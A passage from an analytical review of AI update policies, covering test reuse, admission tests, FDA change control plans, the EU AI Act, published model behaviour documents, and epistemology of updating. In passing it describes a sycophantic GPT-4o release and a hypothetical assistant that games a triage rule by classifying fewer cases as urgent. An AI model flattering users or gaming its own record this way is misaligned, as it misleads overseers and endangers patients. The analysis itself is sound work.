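These results depend on a stable population. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions in which the ranking of two versions kept changing. The strict policy then approved updates that looked better when tested, and its average specificity was 0.687, compared with 0.711 for never updating. They recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably constant before using the policy. A system that learns because its users keep changing may well fail that check.

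The error limit also applies only within each window. A developer that tested an update every five hours would go through more than 100 windows a year, so the policy would permit an expected total of more than 20 bad approvals. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither this policy nor its variant can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts might review a medical device thoroughly every couple of years and leave the approvals in between to an automatic rule. A model that changes several times a day would need much more frequent reviews.

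### Reusing one test set

The policies in those simulations test each update on data collected after the developer has proposed it. Labelled medical data are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse the same test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which four statisticians and scientists from the US Food and Drug Administration helped write, explains why reuse weakens the test. Every result gives the developer some information about the test set, and the developer may use it in the next version without intending to cheat.

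Suppose a developer makes 200 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 400 questions. By chance, the best score will be about 94%. Retesting that variant on the same questions will give 94% again, whereas 400 new questions would probably give about 90%. If the developer bases the next 200 variants on the winner, the new variants will inherit whatever happened to suit those questions, and the gap between test score and true accuracy can grow.

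One protection is to tell the developer less. If the only result is pass or fail, the developer learns one bit of information from each test. It's then possible to count every version that the developer might propose. There is one possible first version. There are two possible second versions, since the developer may react differently to a pass and a fail, and four possible third versions. Over T tests the total is

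1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ᵀ − 1

For ten tests this is 1,023. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among all 1,023. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of approving at least one bad update, each test may have an error rate of only about 0.005%. Few good updates could produce evidence that strong from a test set of ordinary size.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues reduce this drawback by passing the error allowance of each successful update on to later ones. A developer who is confident that every update is good can test the first one at the full 5%. If it passes, the developer can test the second at 5% as well, and so on. But the first failure uses up the allowance, so the developer can't approve any more updates with that test set. A developer who expects some failures can hold back part of the allowance to continue testing after them.

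The more elaborate methods use the fact that successive versions of a model tend to make similar mistakes, so twenty similar updates offer fewer separate chances for error than twenty unrelated ones. One of these methods requires the developer to specify a hypothetical series of updates in advance and gives more credit to real updates that resemble it. In experiments, the new methods controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good updates than earlier corrections did. The guarantee assumes that the developer sees only whether each update passed or failed, but an engineer who reads through the questions a model got wrong learns far more than that.

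### The cost of refusing good updates

A test that rejects every update keeps out harmful ones but also prevents the system from learning. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, a paper about robots, Ma and Wu (2026) argue that evaluators should therefore also count missed opportunities. They define a missed opportunity as a round in which at least one proposed update meets every requirement but the developer adopts no qualifying update.

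Ma and Wu simulated a simple robot that learned to push ten types of object, two at the start and then one at a time. At each of the eight later stages, the training procedure produced four candidate updates. To be admitted, an update had to raise success on the new object by at least five percentage points and lower success on any earlier object by no more than five. They repeated this with 32 random seeds, for a total of 256 rounds.

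Each test compares the new version with an older one on the same starting positions. With three such comparisons, a common statistical method based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 4,229 pairs of attempts per comparison to establish that an old skill hasn't declined by more than five points. It needs this many even if both versions succeed and fail on exactly the same attempts, because it allows for results that vary across their whole possible range. The three comparisons together take 25,374 attempts, more than the largest budget Ma and Wu considered.

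Their alternative counts the pairs in which only one version succeeds. If an update broke a skill in 5% of cases, the chance of seeing no such case in n pairs would be 0.95ⁿ. For n = 117 this is about 0.25%, which is strict enough for the first test in their scheme, so 117 pairs are sufficient when nothing has changed. Later tests need more pairs because the allowed chance of error falls from 3.0% for the first update to 0.8% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. This keeps the total chance of a bad approval below 5% however many updates the developer proposes.

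On the same series of proposals, the alternative method admitted no updates with 200 attempts per stage, 81 of 256 with 2,000, and 229 with 20,000. The Hoeffding method admitted none in any of the three cases. Neither method approved an update that broke the requirements, so a developer who looked only at harmful approvals would have rated them equally.

Ma and Wu then let each decision affect what the robot learned next, again with 2,000 attempts per stage:

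| Training and test | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Train on the new object only, no test | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
| Hoeffding test | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Test that counts differing pairs | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Replay of old examples, no test | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The best result came from training with replay and installing every update without testing it. About 6% of those updates broke the requirements, but only because the robot improved too little on the new object, and none damaged an old skill. Training on the new object alone, also without a test, left the robot worse than if it had never learned. An admission test is therefore most useful when a developer doesn't know whether the training method is safe, and it can make results worse when the method already works well.

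In this toy task, the robot takes one action and always knows which object it is pushing. Ma and Wu also made sure that one of the four proposals never affected old skills, which makes it unusually easy to show that those skills have not declined. Updates to a language model's shared weights probably change many more answers, so a developer would need more test data.

They also tried to reduce the number of real attempts by testing in a simulator. They fitted a simple model of motion to gentle pushes and searched for the action that did best in it. In a world where strong pushes behaved differently, success in the simulator was 40.8 points higher than real success after 256 tries. When they drew new simulated targets for each try, the gap was 41.9 points. As with simulated patients, new test cases don't correct an inaccurate simulator.

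### How long to wait between updates

A developer can also reduce the number of harmful updates by installing fewer updates overall. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, October 2026) proposes a method that sets the dates of all updates before training the models. The method looks for the schedule that gives users the best average performance while keeping the expected number of harmful updates below a fixed limit. An update is harmful if the new version is worse than the one it replaces.

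Waiting helps because steady improvement adds up faster than random variation. Suppose each round of retraining improves a model's true score by an average of one point, with a standard deviation of two. After h rounds, the average gain is h points, but the standard deviation has grown only to 2√h. Over 16 rounds, the developer then has these choices:

| Install a new version | Chance that each update is harmful | Expected harmful updates | Average gap behind the newest version |
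|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 31% | 4.9 | 0 points |
| Every 4 rounds | 16% | 0.6 | 1.5 points |
| Every 16 rounds | 2.3% | 0.02 | 7.5 points |

For a long series of rounds, Zhou and colleagues show that the best waiting time is roughly

(2 × standard deviation² / average gain²) × ln(total rounds / budget)

Because of the logarithm, extra safety adds little waiting. In this example, making the budget ten times stricter adds only about 18 rounds to each wait, however strict the budget already was. Under the formula, a developer should update more often when improvement is fast and reliable, and wait longer when it is slow or noisy.

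Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on records from the International Stroke Trial, a large study of aspirin and heparin. To plan a schedule, they needed many earlier learning runs to estimate how performance usually develops. In the simulation with the most reliable improvement and a budget of 0.01 harmful updates, their schedule achieved 82% of the gain from updating every round, compared with 53% for the best fixed interval. A simpler rule that divided the risk equally among the updates came within six percentage points of their method in every setting.

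The method's schedule did at least as well as the alternatives at every budget, partly because the comparison used the same estimates for which the method had found the best schedule. If those estimates are wrong, a schedule can exceed its budget. Every harmful update also counts equally against the budget, whether the loss is 0.1 points or 20.

The theory also assumes that the installed version doesn't affect the data used to train later ones. Cursor's models violate this assumption, since each one learns from users' reactions to its own suggestions. A clinic could still schedule updates in advance and test each one before installing it, which would catch some of the bad versions that a schedule alone would let through.

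### Change control plans for medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices often have to describe their updates before the new models exist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such devices before sale, and a significant change can require another review. A manufacturer can avoid this for changes that it has described in a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

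- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and install them. This covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without asking again. The guidance consists of recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

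*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient could appear in both the training data and the test data. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the previous one for particular groups of patients. Keeping the original targets guards against bio-creep in the overall results. The comparison for groups of patients is always with the previous version, so small losses for one group could in principle add up over several updates.

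Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found one in the public summaries of 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. More than half of the 28 were for radiology. The FDA's guidance on these plans came out only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since. But *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in May on a research letter which found that most manufacturers still weren't using them.

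A device that has a plan doesn't necessarily learn by itself. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or for replacing the model at will. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices. Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed devices as generally locked, with controlled testing before any change. That description allows for exceptions, but devices that learn continuously must be rare if they exist at all.

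### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has provisions for systems that keep learning. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

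Article 43(4) makes an exception for learning systems. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of the emergency software could document that it will retrain the model each month on new cases and install the result only if it passes certain tests. The exception wouldn't cover a later change to make the software predict how long patients would stay in hospital.

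The Act doesn't specify how much detail the description needs, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes. "We will retrain the model to improve accuracy" would allow almost any update, but developers can't list exact weight changes in advance. The FDA's three-part plan is the most developed template for a description between these extremes.

Article 15 addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any that remain. Suppose the emergency software ranks older patients too low. Doctors then see them later and record fewer urgent diagnoses for them, and a model retrained on those records will rank older patients even lower. The article sets no numerical limit, so the provider has to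 decide how to measure such a loop and how much is acceptable.

These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Makers of medical AI must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which an update can trigger a new assessment. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the resulting cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell models that don't change after release. A proposed reform would add change control plans to the regulation. These would help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee, and the changes an innovative learning system will need are often hard to predict.

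### Published behaviour documents

No comparable law sets out how a general-purpose chatbot must behave after an update, but some developers publish their own standards for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Neither document is tied to a single version, so an evaluator can judge successive versions by the same text. If a new model flatters users more than the last one did, for example, the evaluator can use the text to judge whether the change is drift or learning.

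A written rule prevents a bad update only if someone tests whether updates follow it. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic, but two months later the company released a sycophantic GPT-4o update without having tested for sycophancy. A developer could reduce this risk by linking each written requirement to at least one admission test and listing the requirements that have none. Even a complete set of tests would leave gaps, because the people writing the rules would not foresee some problems, such as a model mentioning goblins too often.

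Many of the requirements also need interpretation. People can disagree about whether an answer is honest or merely tactful, and developers often use a language model to grade thousands of answers. If each version grades its successor, a small change in how the grader scores honesty can pass from one version to the next, and the standard can drift as the reference did in Feng and colleagues' simulations. To detect this, a developer can keep an old grader in use or regularly check the current one against a fixed set of answers that people have graded.

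The companies decide when to amend these documents. Users and business customers can adjust a model's behaviour only within the limits the documents set. Anthropic has asked Claude models for comments on its constitution, but the company makes the final decision.

A company needs this power, because experience may show that a rule was wrong. If a rule against interpreting test results keeps urgent information from patients, the right response is to change it. But the power to amend also allows a company to make an update conform by rewriting the norm. Suppose users complain about refusals, and the company responds by training the next model to refuse less and relaxing the rule at the same time:

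| Share of answers that conform | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 97% |
| New model | 70% | 96% |

If the company reports each model's score only under the rule in force at the time, conformity appears to have risen from 95% to 96%. Scoring both models under both rules shows that the new model would have failed the old rule, so the change in the rule needs its own justification. An evaluator can calculate all four scores if the company keeps dated copies of the document and access to the old model.

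Outsiders can criticise an amendment once the company publishes it, but they can't block it. A medical device manufacturer has less freedom, because the FDA reviews its change control plan before the manufacturer can rely on it.

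## Outcomes, reliability or conformity: the arguments

A regulator or company that writes a rule for updates needs a reason to choose it over others, and an obvious one is that following it leads to better outcomes. But if that is the only reason, conformity matters only as a means to those outcomes, and an evaluator should drop the rule wherever it makes outcomes worse. Philosophers have developed the argument from better outcomes most precisely for conditionalisation, the Bayesian rule for updating credences. They write about ideal reasoners and do not extend their results to software such as a coding assistant or a clinic's assistant.

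### Why conditionalising has the best expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, prove that, under certain conditions, a learner should expect conditionalising to make its credences more accurate than any other policy would. Take the coding assistant again, with its credence of 0.2 in a bug and a test that fails with probability 0.8 if the bug is there and 0.2 if it isn't. Before running the test, it can calculate the squared error to expect from each policy:

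| Policy | Credence after a failure | Credence after a pass | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.160 |
| Move too little after a failure | 0.3 | 0.059 | 0.130 |
| Conditionalise | 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.118 |
| Move too far after a failure | 0.7 | 0.059 | 0.130 |

The test fails 32% of the time. In those cases, moving to 0.7 when 0.5 is right adds 0.04 (0.2²) to the expected error, or about 0.013 averaged over all cases.

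*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives a short proof that shows why this holds generally. Suppose the learner will find out which of several mutually exclusive pieces of evidence is true. For each piece, take the learner's old credences conditional on that evidence. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, these conditional credences have a better expected score than any others when the expectation is calculated using them, so adopting them is the best choice if that evidence turns out to be true. The expected score of the whole policy is the sum of its expected scores for each piece of evidence, weighted by that evidence's prior probability. A policy that always adopts the conditional credences therefore has the best expected score overall.

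To get from this calculation to a norm for updating, the argument needs six premises:

- Credences are good to the extent that they are accurate.
- The measure of accuracy is strictly proper.
- Exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence is true, and the learner learns whichever one it is.
- The learner can choose only among policies that depend on its evidence. Otherwise the best policy would be to believe every truth and no falsehood.
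- The rational policy is the one with the best expected accuracy, judged by the learner's credences before the evidence arrives.
- A learner that ought to plan to update in a certain way ought to carry out the plan when the evidence comes.

Topey, in *Best Laid Plans*, points out that Greaves and Wallace leave the last premise unstated. It needs a defence, because a learner that receives new evidence discovers that its old credences were missing something, and it is unclear why it should still be guided by them. Using its new credences instead wouldn't help, since under a strictly proper rule any coherent set of credences has the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated from that same set.

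If all six premises hold, the outcome standard justifies the norm, but only in terms of the outcomes that the prior leads the learner to expect. Suppose half of the functions the assistant examines contain the bug, rather than a fifth. Conditionalising from 0.2 then gives an average error of 0.215. Moving too far after a failure gives a lower average error, 0.175, because the overreaction partly makes up for the bad prior.

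*An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* defends conditionalization without relying on expected accuracy. A dominance argument shows that one option is more accurate than another whatever the world is like. Such an argument can show that a learner's prior and its plan for updating don't fit together, but not that the prior is any good.

### Learners that can be wrong about their evidence

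The proof assumes that a learner learns a piece of evidence exactly when it is true. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argues that this often fails. For example, someone might learn from the radio that it is raining in Singapore, but it could rain there without their finding out. Treating the evidence as "the radio is reporting rain" doesn't solve the problem, because the listener might hear only static while the report goes out. Even a description of the listener's own experience has this problem, because people can fail to notice a newsreader's accent or a pause between words.

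Schoenfield proves that the best policy in general is to conditionalise on having learned the evidence, not on the evidence itself. This makes a difference when the way evidence arrives is itself informative. Suppose that the bug sometimes crashes the tool that reports test results, so half of the failures in buggy functions go unreported. All other results reach the assistant:

| What the assistant learns | Probability | Credence from conditionalising on the result | Credence from conditionalising on having learned it |
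|---|---|---|---|
| The test failed | 24% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The test passed | 68% | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Nothing | 8% | 0.20 | 1 |

If no report arrives, there must be a bug, but an assistant that considers only the content of the reports it receives leaves its probability of a bug at 0.2. Its expected error is 0.149, compared with 0.091 under Schoenfield's policy. Products that learn from ratings have a similar problem if dissatisfied users tend to leave without rating anything.

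A learner can also treat something false as evidence. If a patient says that the clinic closes at five, an assistant that takes the closing time itself as evidence becomes certain of it. If the assistant instead conditionalises on the fact that the patient said so, it can allow for the patient being wrong.

When the assumptions of Greaves and Wallace's proof hold, the two policies give the same credences. Either way, the learner ends up certain of what it has learned. Philosophers known as externalists think a rational learner can be unsure of this. A language model that has summarised a long document might be in that position if it can't determine whether a figure came from the document or from its own guess. Schoenfield shows that anyone who measures rationality by expected accuracy has to accept this certainty, so externalists have to give up that measure. She doesn't claim to have refuted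 externalism.

Her theorem compares policies that the learner carries out perfectly. A learner that mistakes its evidence may misapply any policy, as when someone glances at a clock without numerals and reads the time as a minute later than it is. Part of the result still holds for a learner that is confident enough of identifying its evidence correctly. Where the two policies differ, such a learner should expect to do better by trying to conditionalise on having learned the evidence and identified it correctly than by trying to conditionalise on the evidence alone. The proof shows only that some level of confidence is enough, and that level could be very close to certainty.

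### Credences that affect what they are about

The proof also assumes that adopting a credence doesn't change the facts. Suppose an assistant tells a patient how likely she is to give up smoking, and a more hopeful forecast makes her more likely to succeed:

chance of success = 0.2 + 0.6 × stated probability

| Stated probability | Resulting chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
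| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, yet it has the worst expected score. Extreme forecasts misstate the chance but score better because they make the result easier to predict. An update policy that rewards accuracy here therefore rewards influencing patients, and telling this patient that she has no hope scores as well as telling her that she is certain to succeed.

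The usual calculation avoids this result by holding the chance fixed when comparing forecasts. That is reasonable for a forecast about a bug, since the assistant's belief doesn't affect whether the bug exists. But it gives the wrong expected score for a forecast that changes people's behaviour. Philosophers disagree about which calculation captures what it means to aim at the truth. A developer can avoid part of the dispute by scoring some forecasts that users never see, although this won't show how visible forecasts affect people.

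### A bonus for the best explanation

Accuracy may also be the wrong aim. The philosopher Igor Douven has defended a rule that gives extra credence to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. In a simple version, the learner multiplies each prior by its likelihood as usual, adds a fixed bonus to the best explanation, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the bonus is 0.1, a failed test raises the coding assistant's credence in a bug to

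(0.16 + 0.1) / (0.32 + 0.1) = 0.62

instead of 0.5. This raises the expected squared error from 0.118 to 0.122. In return, the learner can become confident in a true hypothesis sooner, and Douven has argued that this is sometimes worth more than the accuracy it costs.

Suppose a company holds back a function when the assistant's credence that it has a bug is above 0.6. Releasing a function with the bug costs the company 10, and holding back a sound one costs it 4. After a failed test, half of the functions have the bug, so releasing one costs 5 on average and holding it back costs 2. Douven's rule saves the company money here because it raises the credence above 0.6, while conditionalising doesn't.

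But the company could get the same benefit by conditionalising and lowering its threshold to 4/14, or about 0.29. The proof in *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* covers practical choices as well as credences, so a learner that can choose the best action given its credences can't expect, by its own prior, to do better with another rule. Douven's rule can still do better if someone else has fixed the threshold or if the prior is wrong. Both are common in deployed software, where a developer often can't adjust every decision that depends on a model's output. Even then, correcting the threshold or the prior is usually better than adopting a rule whose errors happen to offset the existing one.

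### Following a policy and trying to follow it

The figure of 0.118 for conditionalising assumes that the assistant does it correctly. Suppose it botches 10% of its updates, for instance by misreading the test log, and that its expected error in those cases is 0.40. The average is then

(0.9 × 0.118) + (0.1 × 0.40) = 0.146

A cautious rule that moves only to 0.3 after a failure has an expected error of 0.130. If the assistant never botches this rule, it does better by trying to follow it than by trying to conditionalise, even though conditionalising is better when done correctly. With these numbers, this is true if the assistant botches more than about 4% of its attempts to conditionalise.

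Schoenfield develops this distinction in another paper. In the main example of Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, a pilot works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The readings do support this conclusion, to a degree of 0.99. She then realises that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning, and that pilots in her situation reach the right answer only half the time. Using squared error, her options are:

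| Credence the pilot plans to have | Expected error if she carries out the plan correctly | Expected error from making the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 in whatever the readings support | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the pilot plans to trust the readings, half the time she will have a credence of 0.99 in the truth, and half the time she will have that credence in a falsehood. Schoenfield compares this to planning a holiday on the moon, which would be more exciting than camping, but the plan would lead to a disappointing week at home. Schoenfield concludes that the pilot should plan to have a credence of 0.5. More generally, a reasoner that expects its judgment to be right with probability r should plan to have a credence of r in it. For example, an assistant whose diagnoses of a certain kind of bug are right 80% of the time should plan to be 80% confident in them, however conclusive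 each one seems.

She doesn't think being unable to follow a rule always excuses the learner. A parent who can't help overrating a child's musical talent is still irrational. An unimpaired pilot who has good reason to suspect that she can't reason well from her instruments should also lower her confidence, even though she could do so.

Topey replies that the distinction between following and trying makes no difference to which rule is rational. Greaves and Wallace compare only available rules, meaning those the learner can carry out. For Topey, a rule is available if the learner can reasonably be sure that it will succeed once it commits to the rule. Greaves and Wallace imagine a learner with no cognitive limits that knows this about itself, so conditionalising is available to it. An assistant that botches 10% of its attempts is a different kind of learner:

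| Learner | Best available rule to follow | Best rule to try to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that it never botches an update | Conditionalise (0.118) | Conditionalise (0.118) |
| Knows that it botches 10% of attempts to conditionalise | Cautious rule (0.130) | Cautious rule (0.130) |

The two columns agree in each row. The apparent conflict came from comparing the perfect learner's 0.118 with the imperfect learner's 0.146. Topey's proof also covers a learner that aims at an unavailable rule and ends up doing something else. What it ends up doing counts as an available rule, because the learner can bring it about by aiming at the unavailable one. For the second assistant, conditionalising 90% of the time and blundering 10% is an available rule with an error of 0.146, and the cautious rule beats it. If the assistant blundered only 1% of the time, this mixture would have an error of 0.120,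 and aiming to conditionalise would be the best way to achieve it.

So on Topey's account, the real disagreement is about how idealised a learner we should have in mind. Someone who calls the overproud parent irrational must be thinking of a parent who could avoid the bias. This seems right about the logic, but an evaluator still has to score the assistant that exists, and its figure for conditionalising is 0.146.

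Zendejas Medina (2023, *Just as Planned*) instead questions when a plan becomes binding. He imagines a poker player who has rightly decided to raise if she has the best hand. She does have it, but she can't see her opponents' cards, and the evidence suggests that someone else is ahead. She doesn't have to raise, because she hasn't learned that the condition of her plan is met. Similarly, a learner can learn something without learning that it has learned it. Zendejas Medina accepts Schoenfield's proof that conditionalising on having learned the evidence is the better plan in expected accuracy. But he argues that the learner has to carry out this plan only if it has learned that the plan's condition is met. In his view, the learner should conditionalise on the evidence itself, even if this leaves it unsure what its evidence is.

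If we extend this to the coding assistant, poor average results from trying to conditionalise don't settle how it should respond to a particular test. If the assistant learns that the test failed but misreads the result as a pass, it has responded wrongly to its evidence, whatever policy would have been best to plan. But this is a judgment about one update, and a developer choosing software has to compare average results.

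For that developer, whether the example holds depends mainly on where the errors come from. The comparison assumes that misreading the log causes errors in conditionalising but not in the cautious rule. If misreading gives both rules an error of 0.40 in the same 10% of cases, the cautious rule's average rises to 0.157, and trying to conditionalise is better again. The example also assumes that the developer can't easily fix the errors. Often it can, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro matched an ideal Bayesian on a hard updating task once it could run code. The developer also has to know the error rate, because with only a guess it can't tell whether the assistant's rate is above or below 4%.

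### Reliabilism and deceptive environments

An average that includes botched updates is close to a measure of reliability. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. Setting aside the generality problem (how broadly to define that process), a process can be reliable without using probabilities. If the clinic's website is almost always right, an assistant that copies the opening hours from it every night is reliable, even though it never calculates how likely they are to be correct.

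One objection to reliabilism is called the new evil demon problem. Someone could reason exactly as we do, from experiences just like ours, while a demon produces those experiences. Almost everything this person believes about the world would be false, so the reasoning process wouldn't be reliable there, and reliabilism seems to imply that the beliefs would be unjustified. Many philosophers find this implausible, because the victim has reasoned as well as we have.

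The same thing can happen to software. Suppose two clinics run identical assistants, and each assistant checks its own clinic's website before saving any change of hours. The first clinic's website is right 99% of the time. An attacker controls the second clinic's website, which is right 10% of the time. Most of the changes the second assistant saves are wrong, but nothing is wrong with its code. Moving it to the first clinic would make it reliable.

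A reliabilist can respond by measuring reliability in normal circumstances, as Goldman once did. Both assistants then do well. This measure is suitable for judging whether the update policy is well designed, but a patient at the second clinic needs to know how often the assistant is correct at that clinic. An evaluator can report both figures without deciding which one determines justification. If only the figure for that clinic is poor, the clinic should secure its website before it rewrites the assistant.

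An externalist about evidence can reply that the two learners had different evidence. In one of Zendejas Medina's examples, someone who sees a real hand learns that there is a hand, while someone deceived by a demon learns only that there seems to be one. The deceived person should therefore stay uncertain. On this view, the second assistant went wrong if it became sure of the hours, because it had learned only what the page displayed. But the first assistant couldn't tell the two situations apart either, so a developer couldn't turn this reply into an instruction for both assistants.

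### Learners that certify their own reliability

The other objection concerns how a learner finds out that it is reliable. Suppose a driver trusts her fuel gauge without ever having tested it. She looks at it, believes that the tank is full, notes that the gauge reads full, and concludes that it was right this time. After a month of doing this daily, she concludes that the gauge is extremely accurate. If the gauge is in fact reliable, every belief she used came from a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to count her conclusion as justified. But she hasn't tested the gauge. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

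A belief based on the gauge will agree with the gauge whether or not the gauge is accurate. This agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and by Bayes' theorem her credence in the gauge's accuracy shouldn't change.

An AI system bootstraps if it judges its answers against records that it wrote itself. If the clinic's assistant answers 500 questions from its memory and then marks them against the same memory, it will score 100% even if a fifth of the records are wrong. A second model as grader helps only so far as its errors differ. Suppose that the assistant is right 80% of the time and the grader accepts every correct answer but shares 70% of the assistant's mistakes. The measured accuracy is

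0.80 + (0.20 × 0.70) = 94%

An update that made the two models more alike would raise this score without improving a single answer.

Reliability is still worth measuring, but the evidence for it has to come from a check the system could have failed, such as a call to the clinic or a set of answers that nurses graded independently. A developer can't keep testing each source against another forever, so at some point it has to trust one it hasn't measured. Writing down which sources count as trustworthy is already a step towards a norm.

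### The case for conformity

The best practical argument for stated norms is that someone can check whether they were followed before any harm occurs. The clinic can find out in an afternoon whether a nurse reviewed the training data, but it can't know in advance whether a new version will mislead a particular patient, and estimating how often this will happen may take thousands of simulated conversations. Change control plans for medical devices depend on norms that can be checked early, because a regulator has to decide whether to allow updates that don't exist yet.

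Norms also make it easier to assign responsibility. Suppose a patient gets the wrong dose after an update. If the rule required 500 test questions and the developer ran only 50, the developer is at fault. If the developer ran all 500 and none covered that medicine, the fault may lie with whoever chose the questions. Under a pure outcome standard, the developer could blame bad luck, and the clinic would have trouble proving otherwise. With a rule set in advance, the developer also knows how to avoid blame, which is fairer than inventing the requirement after the accident.

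The difference between following a norm and trying to follow it gives another reason, and it affects which norms to write. Suppose a clinic tells its staff to weigh each patient's correction by how well informed the patient seems. This might be the best rule for someone who applied it perfectly. But if tired staff often misjudge patients, "always check the website" may produce fewer errors, because it is hard to get wrong. This argument ultimately appeals to outcomes, yet it still gives staff a reason to follow the simple rule when they feel sure they could do better, since their confidence, like that of Schoenfield's pilot, may itself be a misjudgment.

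### The case against conformity

A norm can be wrong, as with a rule that keeps urgent test results from patients. Even a well-founded norm can fail outside the conditions that justified it. A developer that required its model to conditionalise only on the content of each report would enforce the less accurate policy whenever missing reports carry information. The proof by Greaves and Wallace wouldn't justify the requirement in those cases, because its assumptions don't hold.

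Norms can also fail to cover problems that nobody foresaw, such as the goblin habit. A general norm such as "don't develop unwanted habits" would cover that habit, but people would have to decide which habits are unwanted after seeing them. The norm would then lose much of the advantage of a rule they can check beforehand.

A system can also follow the letter of a norm but not its purpose. If the rule is to consult the website before saving a correction, an assistant can open the page and save the correction even if the page contradicts it. If the rule is to send urgent cases to a nurse, an assistant that learns from complaints about delays might start classifying fewer cases as urgent. Its record would stay perfect because every case it labelled urgent would still go to a nurse. This is more likely when training rewards a good record, because the update policy then reinforces whatever produces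 one, including a change in how the assistant applies the word "urgent".

Developers can reduce these problems by checking results alongside compliance and by stating the purpose of each rule. If the purpose is that no seriously ill patient should wait, a nurse can review a sample of the cases the assistant classified as routine. But judging whether a purpose was met leaves more room for disagreement than checking a log, so it becomes somewhat less clear who is responsible.

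### Four updates under the three standards

The conflict between the standards is easiest to see in particular updates. Goldman, Schoenfield and the others don't discuss these cases, and the verdicts extend their ideas to software. All four concern the clinic's assistant:

| Update | Outcome | Reliability | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It saves a patient's correction without checking, and the patient is right | Good | Poor, because one in five such corrections is wrong | Breaks a rule that requires a check |
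| It checks the website, where a member of staff has mistyped the closing time | Bad | Good, because the website is right 99% of the time | Follows the rule |
| It saves a false time after three accounts agree on it, all run by one attacker | Bad | Depends on how common such attacks are | Follows a rule that asks for three matching accounts |
| It goes through ten retrainings, each of which lowers accuracy by one point | A small loss each time, ten points in all | Good for one retraining, poor for ten | Each retraining follows a rule that allows a one-point loss |

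In the lucky case, the clinic should keep the new closing time but change the policy that stored it, because a stored fact and the rule for storing facts should be judged separately. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would leave the policy in place, and rewarding correct answers would even strengthen it. Someone who cared only about conformity might delete a true record because of how it was stored.

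The mistyped closing time calls for the opposite response. The clinic needs to correct the record, but its policy may still be the best one available. Abandoning it after one failure would be a mistake if the alternative is to trust patients, who are wrong twenty times as often as the website. Still, one bad outcome is some evidence about reliability. If the website is wrong again next week, the clinic should start to doubt the 99% figure.

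The attack is harder to classify. If honest patients are wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, and all the mistaken ones give the same wrong time, then three matching corrections are wrong in only

0.2³ / (0.2³ + 0.8³) = 1.5%

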